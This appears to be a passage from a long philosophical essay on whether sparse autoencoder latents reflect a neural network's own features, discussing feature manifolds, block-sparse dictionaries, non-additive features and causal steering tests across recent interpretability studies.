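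If two latents can be active at once, four can reproduce the circle exactly, with one pointing in each direction along two perpendicular axes. But their strengths add up to 1.27 on average, while a single latent that points straight at the activation needs a strength of only 1. For a small sparsity penalty λ, very fine tiling therefore lowers the loss by about 0.27λ per activation compared with using four latents, which is an example of the endless splitting that Dorrell derived.

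### When tiling uses up the dictionary

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with a sparsity penalty on this kind of circle. SAEs with four, eight and 24 latents spread them around the circle, and the loss kept falling slightly as each latent covered a smaller arc. They worried that a common manifold could take up latents that would otherwise represent rarer features.

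They worked out when this would happen. Suppose the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to 1/*i*^(1+α), and giving a feature *n* latents reduces its loss in proportion to 1/*n*^β. A small β means that the loss falls slowly, so the feature can go on absorbing latents for a long time. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that a dictionary of *N* latents covers grows only as

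$$D(N)\propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

For example, when α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary 100 times larger covers only about 25 times as many features. A single manifold can cause this shortfall. In one simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were on-or-off features, 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the manifold. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, their SAEs stopped at about two latents per dimension, which for a circle means the four-latent solution. They think this case is more realistic, because Engels and colleagues had seen such variation in a real model, but they don't claim to have settled the matter. Very fine tiling would produce latents whose directions nearly coincide with a neighbour's. They found few of these in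 SAEs from Gemma Scope and many more in the vision model Inception v1, although some of those could be duplicates.

The type of encoder probably matters too. The SAEs in these tests compared each latent's weighted sum with a threshold. A weak activation at the right angle and a strong one at the wrong angle can give similar sums, which a threshold can't easily separate, so a narrow tile stops working once strengths vary. A TopK encoder compares the latents with each other, and the same latents can rank highest however strong the activation is. A TopK SAE may therefore still tile a circle when strengths vary.

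### Tiles in a language model

Bhalla and colleagues looked for tiling in SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B. They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small, fixed group of latents jointly represents the whole manifold. In shattering, each latent covers a different part of it. In dilution, many latents overlap, and no small group represents all of it.

Researchers trained five types of SAE on activations from 500 million tokens. For each manifold, they selected the most useful latents one at a time and measured how much of the manifold the selected latents explained together. The improvement levelled off only after they had selected many more latents than the manifold had dimensions, so the SAEs were in the dilution regime. On the years manifold, for example, some latents responded to the last digit and were active every ten years, while others carried information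 about the decade.

For days of the week, TopK SAEs divided the space around the circle by angle, while SAEs with a sparsity penalty divided it along straight lines. The boundaries between the days' latents therefore depend partly on which encoder the analyst chose, so the artifact view is right about them.

When Bhalla and colleagues compared the SAEs, individual decoder directions matched poorly, but the SAEs arranged the inputs on any one manifold in much the same way. They conclude that different SAEs share the geometry but not the latents. As they also point out, an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, which makes this similarity less impressive. Still, two runs could represent the same circle with entirely different latents, much as the GPT-2 runs covered similar space even though their latents were unstable.

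An analyst who has only the latents that tile a manifold may be able to reconstruct it. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions worked poorly, because latents that cover different parts of a manifold can point in very different directions. Grouping them by which ones tend to be active together, or tend to exclude each other, worked better. This method recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It also found one that nobody had been looking for, about measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts.

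### Blocks instead of single directions

If manifolds are the real units, a dictionary could contain units with several dimensions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, built such dictionaries, which they call block-sparse featurizers. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x}=\sum_{g\in S} z_g D_g$$

where each block *D*_g is a group of *b* directions, *z*_g is a list of *b* strengths that can be positive or negative, and *S* is the small set of active blocks. In two of the three versions, the *k* blocks with the longest lists of strengths are active. Since rotating the axes inside a block doesn't change that length, the method picks out a region of the activation space without treating any single direction in it as a feature. A circle fits into one block with *b* = 2.

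The researchers first tested this on synthetic sums of known circles, spheres and other shapes. The best block for each shape explained 93% to 97% of that shape's variance, compared with 53% for a TopK SAE. Part of this gap was inevitable, because a single latent can't trace out a circle.

Earlier research on Inception v1 had found neurons that detect curves at particular orientations, and SAE latents that fill most of the gaps between them. Fel and colleagues trained a block-sparse dictionary on the same model, and a single block was active for curves at every orientation. As a curve turned through a full circle, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. Three components, which go round once, twice and three times per turn, accounted for 89% of its variance. To check that the faster components were not an artifact of the method, the researchers replaced everything except the slowest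 one with random noise. The second and third components then accounted for 0.04% of the variance each, instead of 18% and 12%.

Fel and colleagues conclude that the presence of multiple SAE latents for curves is "an artifact of the featurizer" and not a property of the network. This is convincing for the latents but not for the neurons, which also divide the orientations between them. The neurons are parts of the network, and later layers receive their outputs separately, so Inception v1 itself has tiles as well as a loop.

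Blocks also gave shorter descriptions of activations in the vision model DINOv3. In one version, which keeps the directions in each block perpendicular, blocks with two to four dimensions were best, and blocks typically used about three dimensions even when 16 were available. In another version, the best size was one to three dimensions. Fel and colleagues are more confident in the general advantage of blocks than in any particular size. Description length can thus favour one kind of unit over another, so the real-patterns view need not treat every dictionary that compresses the data as equally good.

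Some blocks also matched variables the researchers controlled. They rendered twelve objects under a moving sun and found one block that followed the scene's brightness and another that followed the amount of shadow, whatever the object. But they suspect that blocks would suit language less well, so it is too early to assume that the tiles in Llama should all be merged into blocks.

### Whether separate atoms could produce the circle

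Supporters of atomic features reply that a circle can arise from atoms whose strengths are correlated, even if the atoms' directions are unrelated. Peng and colleagues make this argument in an appendix to their theory. Suppose each month has an atom, and a date in late January activates "January" strongly and "February" weakly. Dates near the boundary then lie between the two months. The same happens at every other boundary, including between December and January, so the dates form a closed loop. If each date activated only its own month, all twelve months would be equally far apart and there would be no loop.

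To test the idea, the researchers chose twelve latents related to months from their largest Gemini SAE. They ran the SAE on 366 dates, written as a month and a day, and kept only the twelve activation strengths for each date, discarding the decoder directions. A plot of the main variation in these strengths showed the same kind of structure as a plot of the full embeddings. The result was similar for eight latents and 374 colours, entered as the hexadecimal codes used on web pages. The colour latents also responded to paintings and to descriptions of colours in several languages, so they were not responding only to patterns in the codes.

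This shows that circles are compatible with atoms, but it is weak evidence that the network has the atoms. An SAE that tiled a real circle with overlapping latents would also have strengths that trace a loop. The researchers chose the latents and the range of colours by inspecting the data, so it is harder to know how many other sets would have worked.

One way to distinguish the two accounts is to keep enlarging the dictionary, while allowing enough active latents that they aren't forced to represent combinations. If there are twelve atoms, the same twelve latents should return with the same patterns of activity. If there is only a circle, each latent may cover a narrower arc of it, and the boundaries between latents should move when the random seed changes. Months are a poor choice for this test because their names already divide the year into twelve. Hue, temperature or the orientation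 of a curve would be better, because proponents of the atomic account would have to specify where one atom ends and the next begins without relying on calendar divisions.

Texts that mention two dates offer another test. On a flat circle, January is opposite July and April is opposite October, so adding the positions for either pair gives the same result. An embedding that represented months only this way could not distinguish "January and July" from "April and October". Twelve atoms with independent directions could, because the two pairs would have different sums.

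The second test can fail to separate the accounts if the loop bends through extra dimensions, as the curve manifold in Inception v1 does. A component that goes round twice a year puts January and July at one point and April and October at the opposite point, so the two pairs no longer look alike. A loop with enough such components can have as many dimensions as there are supposed atoms. The main remaining difference between the accounts is then whether the boundaries between the atoms are fixed.

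### Features that do not add up

Blocks allow a feature to have more than one direction, but they still represent an activation as a sum of separate contributions. Lucius Bushnaq, who worked on *Structuring Sparsity*, has argued that a network's features could all be single numbers, each readable along its own direction, without the activation being their sum.

In Bushnaq's example, a language model has features for a thousand animals, such as "elephant" and "parrot". Their directions all lie in a fifty-dimensional space, and the directions of fifty attributes, such as furriness and size, span the same space. Each animal is therefore a particular combination of attributes. The model uses all 1,050 features. Some circuits, meaning small parts of the network that do a specific job, look up facts about elephants. Others use the attributes, for example to predict that a furry animal will bother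 people with allergies. The size attribute may also apply to houses and economies.

A version with two attributes shows why they don't add up. Let "furry" and "large" have perpendicular directions *f* and *l* of length one, and let the direction for "bear" be

$$b = 0.8f + 0.6l$$

The activation for a bear is then just *b*. Reading it along the three directions gives 1 for "bear", 0.8 for "furry" and 0.6 for "large", and each of these is the value that some circuit needs. But adding up the three contributions gives

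$$1\cdot b + 0.8f + 0.6l = 1.6f + 1.2l = 2b$$

which is twice the activation. A dictionary can describe the bear with "bear" alone or with "furry" and "large", but it can't include all three at their correct strengths.

An SAE's training objective would favour latents for animals over latents for attributes. In the full example, representing an animal directly takes one latent with a strength of 1. Representing it by fifty attributes of about equal importance takes fifty latents with strengths of about 0.14, which add up to about 7. The SAE would therefore probably have a latent for elephants and none for size, although the network uses both. With this dictionary, the circuits for animal facts would look simple, but a circuit that uses size would seem to have a thousand small connections, one to each animal. With the attribute dictionary, the size circuit would look simple, but a circuit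 for facts about elephants would seem to have fifty connections.

If all the strengths were halved, one dictionary could contain both sets of features and still give the right total. But then half of what the elephant circuit reads would appear to come from the elephant latent and the other half from the fifty attributes, and the size circuit would have the same problem with the animals. Every strength would be wrong, and both kinds of circuit would look complicated.

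One objection is that the attributes are the real units, since every animal is built from them. On this view, "elephant" is no more basic than "blue square" is in the coloured-shapes network, and the model can't represent an elephant apart from the attributes elephants usually have. Bushnaq replies that some combinations are special because the network has circuits that detect them. Describing those circuits in terms of attributes is possible but makes them hard to understand, as describing a network neuron by neuron often does.

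The reply seems right about which features the network uses. The coloured-shapes network could have circuits that use colour and shape separately, and also a later neuron that responds only to blue squares. It would then use "blue", "square" and "blue square", and neither the six-latent nor the nine-latent dictionary would list all three. But the objection is right that the activations contain nothing extra for "blue square", which is a feature only because of how later layers use it.

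Bushnaq's example is a thought experiment, so we can't learn from it how often real networks work this way. Bushnaq suspects this is common, because there is no obvious reason for different circuits to divide up the activations the same way.

### Realism about structure and realism about latents

These cases show the difference between two claims. Realism about latents is the claim that the units in a good dictionary are the network's own units. Realism about structure is the claim that there are facts, independent of the analyst's method, about how a network arranges its activations and which differences in them it can use. Realism about structure can be true even if realism about latents is false. For example, if a network represents days on a plain circle, it is a fact about the network that Sunday lies between Saturday and Monday, but there is no similar fact about whether it has seven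 day latents or 14.

The circle partly supports the artifact view, because the number of tiles and their boundaries can depend on dictionary size, sparsity and the type of encoder. But the order of the days stays the same when the tiles change, so it doesn't follow that the analyst's choices produced everything the latents describe.

On the real-patterns view, dictionaries with seven, 14 and 28 latents can all be right, since each gives a useful approximation. But the circle explains why they all work, why the error falls as it does and why rotating the tiles makes no difference. None of the dictionaries explains why the other two work. Someone who accepts several real patterns can still hold that one of them is more fundamental.

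Realists about atomic features could count whole manifolds, rather than single directions, as the atoms, but they would then have to say how to divide up manifolds. Hue and lightness could be one surface or two separate features, and a method that lets the analyst choose the size of the blocks may not settle which. Bushnaq's example is a more serious problem for them, because it shows that a model can have definite features without its activations being a sum of them. The model with a thousand animals has a definite list of 1,050 features, as feature realists say it should. No dictionary can include them all at the right strengths, and an analyst can't determine from the activations alone which of them later layers use.

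## Whether causal tests favour one dictionary

To learn which directions later layers use, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes. In the best-known example, Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. The public could briefly talk to this version of the model in May 2024, and it mentioned the bridge in conversations about almost anything.

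Realists can argue from such results that the latent is real. Raising it changed what the model wrote in the way you would expect from its label, so the latent is a cause, and causes must be real parts of the network. Hacking argued similarly that electrons are real because physicists can spray them at things. If the argument works, a causal test might favour one dictionary over its rivals.

### What an intervention has to leave alone

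The standard philosophical account of this kind of test comes from James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, *X* causes *Y* if some way of changing *X* would change *Y*, provided that the change reaches *Y* only through *X*. Drug trials use placebos for this reason, since taking a pill also raises a patient's hopes, which may speed recovery by themselves. The definition applies at any scale, so interest rates can be causes as well as molecules, and a latent can be a cause without being a neuron.

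The bridge experiment is a precise intervention only relative to the dictionary it used, in which the researchers changed one latent and left the others alone. Another dictionary might represent the bridge with separate latents for bridges, landmarks and San Francisco, and the same edit would then change all three at once. An intervention that changes several variables together is called "fat-handed", and researchers can't tell from it which variable caused the effect. Because an edit's precision depends on the dictionary, it can't be a reason for choosing that dictionary.

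The experiment also doesn't show what the latent represents. Williams and colleagues recommend using the philosophers' distinction between a representation's vehicle, such as a direction in activation space, and its content, such as the bridge. Steering acts on the vehicle, so a direction that makes a model talk about the bridge might represent the bridge or something closer to an intention to mention it.

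### One vector under two descriptions

Suppose one dictionary has a latent for dogs, with direction *a*, and a latent for whatever sets labradors apart from other dogs, with direction *b*. The two directions are perpendicular and have length one. A second dictionary has a single labrador latent whose direction combines parent and child:

$$c = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}$$

Steering with this latent at strength *s* adds the vector

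$$s\,c = \frac{s}{\sqrt2}\,a + \frac{s}{\sqrt2}\,b$$

An analyst with the first dictionary can make the same change by adding *s*/√2 of each of its two latents, so the later layers receive the same numbers. If the model starts writing about labradors, one analyst will attribute this to the labrador latent and the other to two latents acting together.

The same holds for any two dictionaries. Let *F* stand for everything the network computes after this layer. Let *D* and *D*′ be the two sets of directions, and let *t* and *t*′ be the amounts of each direction that the analysts add. Then

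$$D\,t = D'\,t' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F(x + D\,t) = F(x + D'\,t')$$

Most dictionaries have more directions than the activation space has dimensions, so a suitable *t*′ nearly always exists, though it may involve many latents and negative amounts.

Switching latents off is slightly different, because the two dictionaries lead to different experiments. If the activation for a labrador is *a* + *b*, zeroing the first dictionary's dog latent removes only *a*, while zeroing the second dictionary's labrador latent removes both *a* and *b*. The results may well differ, but both results are true of the network, and either analyst could run the other's experiment by subtracting the same vector.

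### Several vectors with one effect

Steering doesn't even single out a vector. For a small change *v* to the activation, the change in the output is approximately *Jv*, where the matrix *J* records how sensitive each output is to each number in the activation. If the output is insensitive to some other vector *w*, then *Jw* = 0 and

$$J(v+w) = Jv$$

Steering with *v* + *w* therefore has the same effect as steering with *v*. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many quite different vectors produced the same behaviour in experiments on five traits in two language models. Changing the prompts or the method of finding the vectors did not reveal which vector was right.

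The study didn't test whether a preference for sparsity would narrow the choice of direction. Supporters of SAEs could say that it would, but in that case the preference for sparsity would determine the direction, and steering would confirm only that the direction works.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a successful steering vector a "control handle". Showing that the vector corresponds to a variable in the model's own computation takes more evidence, such as evidence that it works on different kinds of text and combines sensibly with the rest of the computation. Testing how features combine could help researchers compare dictionaries. If they can change "dog" and "labrador" in any combination and each keeps its own effect, that is a reason to treat the two features as separate variables.

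Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, sum up the problem as "Validation is not identification." None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five treated success on some measure as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so partially. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but its coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they were unlikely to find any that existed.

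For SAEs, the main unstated assumption is that the dictionary matches the model's own set of features. Lin and Liu add that, without a canonical set, an SAE's decomposition would be arbitrary up to rotation, which is an overstatement. A randomly rotated dictionary would generally reconstruct the activations much worse with only a few active latents. Rival dictionaries exist, but there are far fewer of them than there would be if any rotation worked equally well.

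### The pigeon and the scarlet triangle

If the features in both dictionaries are causes, those in one may still be better causes. The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed a way of comparing causes in *Mental Causation* (1992). He imagined a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. The pigeon sees a scarlet triangle and pecks at it, and the question is whether it pecked because the triangle was red or because it was scarlet.

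Yablo answers that Sophie pecked because the triangle was red. She would still have pecked if it had been crimson, so "scarlet" includes detail that made no difference. "Coloured" includes too little, since she ignores green triangles. Yablo calls a cause proportional to its effect if it includes enough to bring the effect about and nothing unnecessary. He wanted to show that the physical details of the brain need not rule out mental causes, just as the triangle's being scarlet does not rule out its being red as the cause.

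Scarlet still counts as a cause on Woodward's definition, because changing the triangle from scarlet to green would stop the pecking. Woodward holds that proportionality makes a causal explanation better but is not required for something to be a cause. This seems right, since it would be odd to say that the triangle's scarlet colour had nothing to do with the peck.

Which property best explains an effect also depends on the effect. Suppose a second pigeon pecks only at scarlet. If both pigeons peck at the same scarlet triangle, its redness best explains the first pigeon's peck, but "red" is too broad for the second pigeon's, and "scarlet" is proportional.

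### A broad latent and its successors

Bricken and colleagues' base64 latent split into latents for digits, letters and encoded text. In a hypothetical experiment, half the tokens are base64, divided equally among these three kinds. The model shows two effects, simplified so that each either happens or doesn't. It continues in base64 after every base64 token, and it makes a digit less likely as the next token only after a base64 digit.

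The table shows how many bits it takes to state which latents are on, and how many bits of information this gives about each effect. The last row adds a random split of the base64 tokens between two latents.

| Latents | Bits to state | Bits about continuing in base64 | Bits about marking down digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad base64 latent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Digit latent alone | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
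| Digit, letter and encoded-text latents | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Two random halves | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

The broad latent is proportional to the first effect, because it determines whether the effect happens and contains no other information. The digit latent is proportional to the second effect for the same reason. The three narrow latents together determine both effects, but for each effect they include some detail that makes no difference to it. So the parent latent and one of its children are each a good cause of a different effect.

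The random halves never do better than the broad latent, whatever the effect, and they always take more bits to describe. Causal tests can therefore reject a dictionary that separates cases the network treats the same. But they don't favour either the broad latent or the digit latent until someone specifies what needs explaining.

### Choosing the variables

Woodward discusses the general question in *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2016) and suggests preferring variables that we can change independently of each other and whose changes have definite effects. Total cholesterol is a standard example of a bad variable. It is mostly the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, and on the traditional view LDL raises the risk of heart disease while HDL lowers it. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no definite effect on that risk, because it depends on which kind went up.

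Being a base64 token has no single effect on how strongly the model predicts a digit next, because digits and letters influence that prediction differently. The broad latent's decoder direction, by contrast, is one fixed vector, so raising the latent makes the same change every time. But that vector may be a blend of the three kinds of base64 token that no real token would produce. Steering with it can therefore give a definite result without showing what ordinary base64 tokens do.

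Nested features are hard to vary independently. Every labrador is a dog, so no text can describe a labrador without also describing a dog. An experimenter can add the labrador direction inside the network without the dog direction, but later layers may never have received such an activation in training. A strange output would then show little about what the labrador direction normally does.

A sceptic could object that these criteria still depend on the analyst's interests, since someone has to decide which effects matter, how much detail is too much and which combinations are worth testing. Causal tests would then only move the arbitrariness from the choice of dictionary to the choice of question.

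### A task with known variables

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) made the question explicit by choosing a task that earlier researchers had already traced through GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a book to" with "Mary". The three attributes that matter are the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

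The researchers first built a dictionary from these attributes. The vector for each value, such as "the other name is Mary", was the average activation for sentences with that value, minus the average for all sentences. To edit an activation, they subtracted the vector for the old value and added the one for the new value. More than 80% of the time, the model then made the same prediction as when they replaced the whole activation with one from a sentence that had the new value.

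They then tried to make the same edits with SAEs, picking latents with a search procedure that didn't use their labels. With SAEs trained on sentences from the task, editing two to six latents could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name itself. SAEs trained on ordinary web text often needed edits to 32 or more latents for a noticeable effect, and these edits sometimes replaced almost everything the SAE had represented. The web-text SAEs did about as well as control SAEs that had random decoder directions and learned only their other parameters from the task sentences.

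This is a poor result for the web-text SAEs, although Makelov and colleagues had not tuned them thoroughly, and most had only 2 to 12 active latents on average. Counting the latents that an edit requires also avoids the problem with the steering algebra, because even though two dictionaries can always describe the same vector, one may need a single latent and the other 32.

The order of the names is an attribute with only two values, yet the task-trained SAEs often used ten or more latents for it. Each latent was active on a small group of sentences with no obvious meaning in common. The groups were more similar across training runs and datasets than expected by chance, so they were not just noise from one run. But Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model with only two clusters of data, where an SAE with enough latents could reach a lower loss by splitting the clusters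 than by using one latent for each. If these latents have the same influence on which name the model picks, they are like the random halves in the table.

The comparison favours one dictionary, but on a task whose sentences varied only in the chosen attributes. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that other choices of attributes could be just as consistent with the model's computation. Their dictionary is also not useful for sentences outside this task, whereas the SAEs trained on web text had to cover all kinds of subjects.

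### Whether splitting dilutes a latent's effect

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculated from model weights how each latent's direction would influence the next layer's attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. They called a latent a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, it would direct more than 95% of the attention to only ten other latents. In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of latents were query specialists, compared with 10% in Llama-3.1-8B, whose SAEs had twice as many latents. Liu and Deng suggest that feature splitting may explain the difference, because if several narrow latents share the role of a broad one, each may look unimportant when tested alone.

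In one argument, a broad latent with direction *x* splits into two latents with directions α*x* and (1 − α)*x*. A head responds in proportion to a direction's length, so the first new latent scores only α times as much as the original.

The algebra is correct, but it leaves out a step in Liu and Deng's measurement. Before calculating the scores, they pass each direction through the model's normalization, which rescales it to a standard size, so the factor α cancels and both new latents score the same as the old one. Dilution is still possible if the new latents point in different directions. For a head that reads only along *x*, a latent at 45 degrees to *x* would keep 71% of the original score. Nobody measured this, and the comparison is between different models as well as different dictionary sizes. A proper test would train SAEs of several sizes on the same layer.

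The weight-based scores predict real effects. Liu and Deng switched off query specialists and compared each with an ordinary latent that was active on the same token and had a decoder direction of similar length. At every layer tested, switching off the specialist changed the head's attention more in at least 93% of pairs, typically by a factor of 43 or more. Many latents therefore have specific causal roles, whatever explains the difference between Gemma and Llama.

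*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) gives more direct evidence that an effect can be spread across many latents. Steering methods usually rank latents by how differently they respond to examples with and without the desired behaviour, then use the highest-ranked ones. Working with Gemma-2-2B, Liu, Wang and Zou started from the top 100 latents, kept the first 50, and replaced the rest with 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 sets made this way steered the model better than the original 100.

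The researchers suspected that splitting had left some useful latents with low scores, so they tried replacing part of the selection with latents whose directions were similar to those of the top-ranked latents. This helped in all 24 comparisons, across two models, three tasks and four ranking methods, but usually by less than two percentage points. The largest gain was 4.5 points, in making Llama-2-7B less toxic. The results fit the idea that split latents share an effect. However, latents can have similar directions without having split from a common parent, and the study did not compare dictionary sizes.

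### Latents that respond and latents that act

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that the inputs that activate a latent are a poor guide to what it does. One latent in Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary". Raising it moderately had no noticeable effect, and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school". Another latent made the model write a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair, although the words that activated it had no obvious connection to hair.

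The researchers gave each latent an output score, which measures how much increasing the latent's activation promotes the words its decoder direction points to. Latents rarely had both a high output score and a close match between those words and the ones that activated them. On a steering benchmark, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average result from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Prompting the model instead scored about 1.07.

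These tests compare latents within a dictionary, and all the dictionaries had about 16,000 latents, so the tests can't show whether a larger or smaller dictionary would be better. The output score is also a narrow measure of causation, because a latent that directs attention in the next layer, like Liu and Deng's query specialists, may have large effects without promoting any particular word. A low score is a reason not to steer with a latent, but the network may still use it.

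### Training a dictionary on its effects

Researchers can make causal effects part of a dictionary's training instead of testing for them afterwards. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced GPT-2's activations at one layer with the SAE's output and trained the SAE to preserve the model's predictions rather than reconstruct the activations. For about the same loss of accuracy in the model's predictions, this SAE needed an average of 28 active latents per token, against 69 for an ordinary SAE. It also used fewer latents overall, and their directions were less tightly clustered, which suggests less splitting.

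When Braun and colleagues trained an SAE with this method using a different random seed, it learned quite different latents. Its output also led to different activations in later layers than the original model's, even though the final predictions were similar. Many dictionaries can apparently produce the same predictions through different intermediate activations. This seems to weaken the realist's hope that the method removes distinctions the network doesn't use and leaves its real features.

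The researchers then also required the SAE to preserve the activations in later layers. This narrowed the range of solutions considerably, and separate runs now learned similar latents. The SAE also needed only about 15,000 latents in total, compared with 26,000 for the ordinary SAE.

Training SAEs on their effects in the network can discourage distinctions that have no consequences, but it doesn't remove the incentive to combine features that the network uses separately. These SAEs are still penalised for the total strength of their active latents. A single "blue square" latent has a lower penalty than "blue" and "square" latents together, and it leads to the same activations in every later layer.

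### Eighty-five circuits for one function

The conflicting explanations in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* are more troubling than broad and narrow latents, which are at least compatible with each other. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tried to explain the network as a set of simple logic gates, and it was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

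They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that computed the function perfectly by themselves. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent logic-gate interpretations each, more than 45,000 in total. The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched their steps. Neurons counted as a match only if changing them had the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. There were 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

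When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. This gives realists some support, since a language model has to do many things with the same parts. But no network in the main experiments had exactly one circuit interpretation.

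These networks have only two inputs, so there are few situations in which rival explanations could disagree. Each explanation also depends on dividing each neuron's continuous activity into "true" and "false", and there can be many ways to do this. The weights determine what would happen after any change to a neuron, but the translation into logic gates isn't unique. Similarly, a language model's weights determine the result of every intervention, but those results may fit more than one account of the model's parts.

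### Whether a cause can be relative and still belong to the network

If a realist tried to keep the analyst's interests out by treating the model's whole output as the effect, the best dictionary would be close to one with a separate latent for every data point. Almost any change to an activation slightly shifts some word's probability, so the proportional cause of the whole output would include nearly every detail of the activation. To get a more useful dictionary, someone has to decide which differences in the output are worth explaining.

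The best description therefore depends on the question, much as a train's speed depends on what you measure it against. The train still has a definite speed relative to the platform. Similarly, an analyst can choose to ask why the model marked down digits, but has no say in whether the digit latent makes a difference.

The analyst's interests don't have to determine every effect being tested. One attention head may respond in the same way to every base64 token, while another responds differently to digits and letters. The broad variable is then proportional to the first head's response, and the digit variable to the second's. Both heads existed before anyone trained an SAE. An analyst still has to decide whether to study single heads or whole layers, but the network can use information at several levels of detail.

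Units can therefore be relative to the analyst and still be causes that belong to the network. The realist's argument from intervention supports the claim that they are causes, but it can't establish that only one dictionary contains the causes. The artifact view is right that the analyst's question helps to determine which units are best, but it would be wrong to conclude that the units have no causal role of their own. The artifact view is more plausible for units like Chanin and colleagues' "starts with S" latent. That latent failed to activate on "short", which made it a worse guide to the model's spelling, and nobody has found another effect for which it would be a better one.
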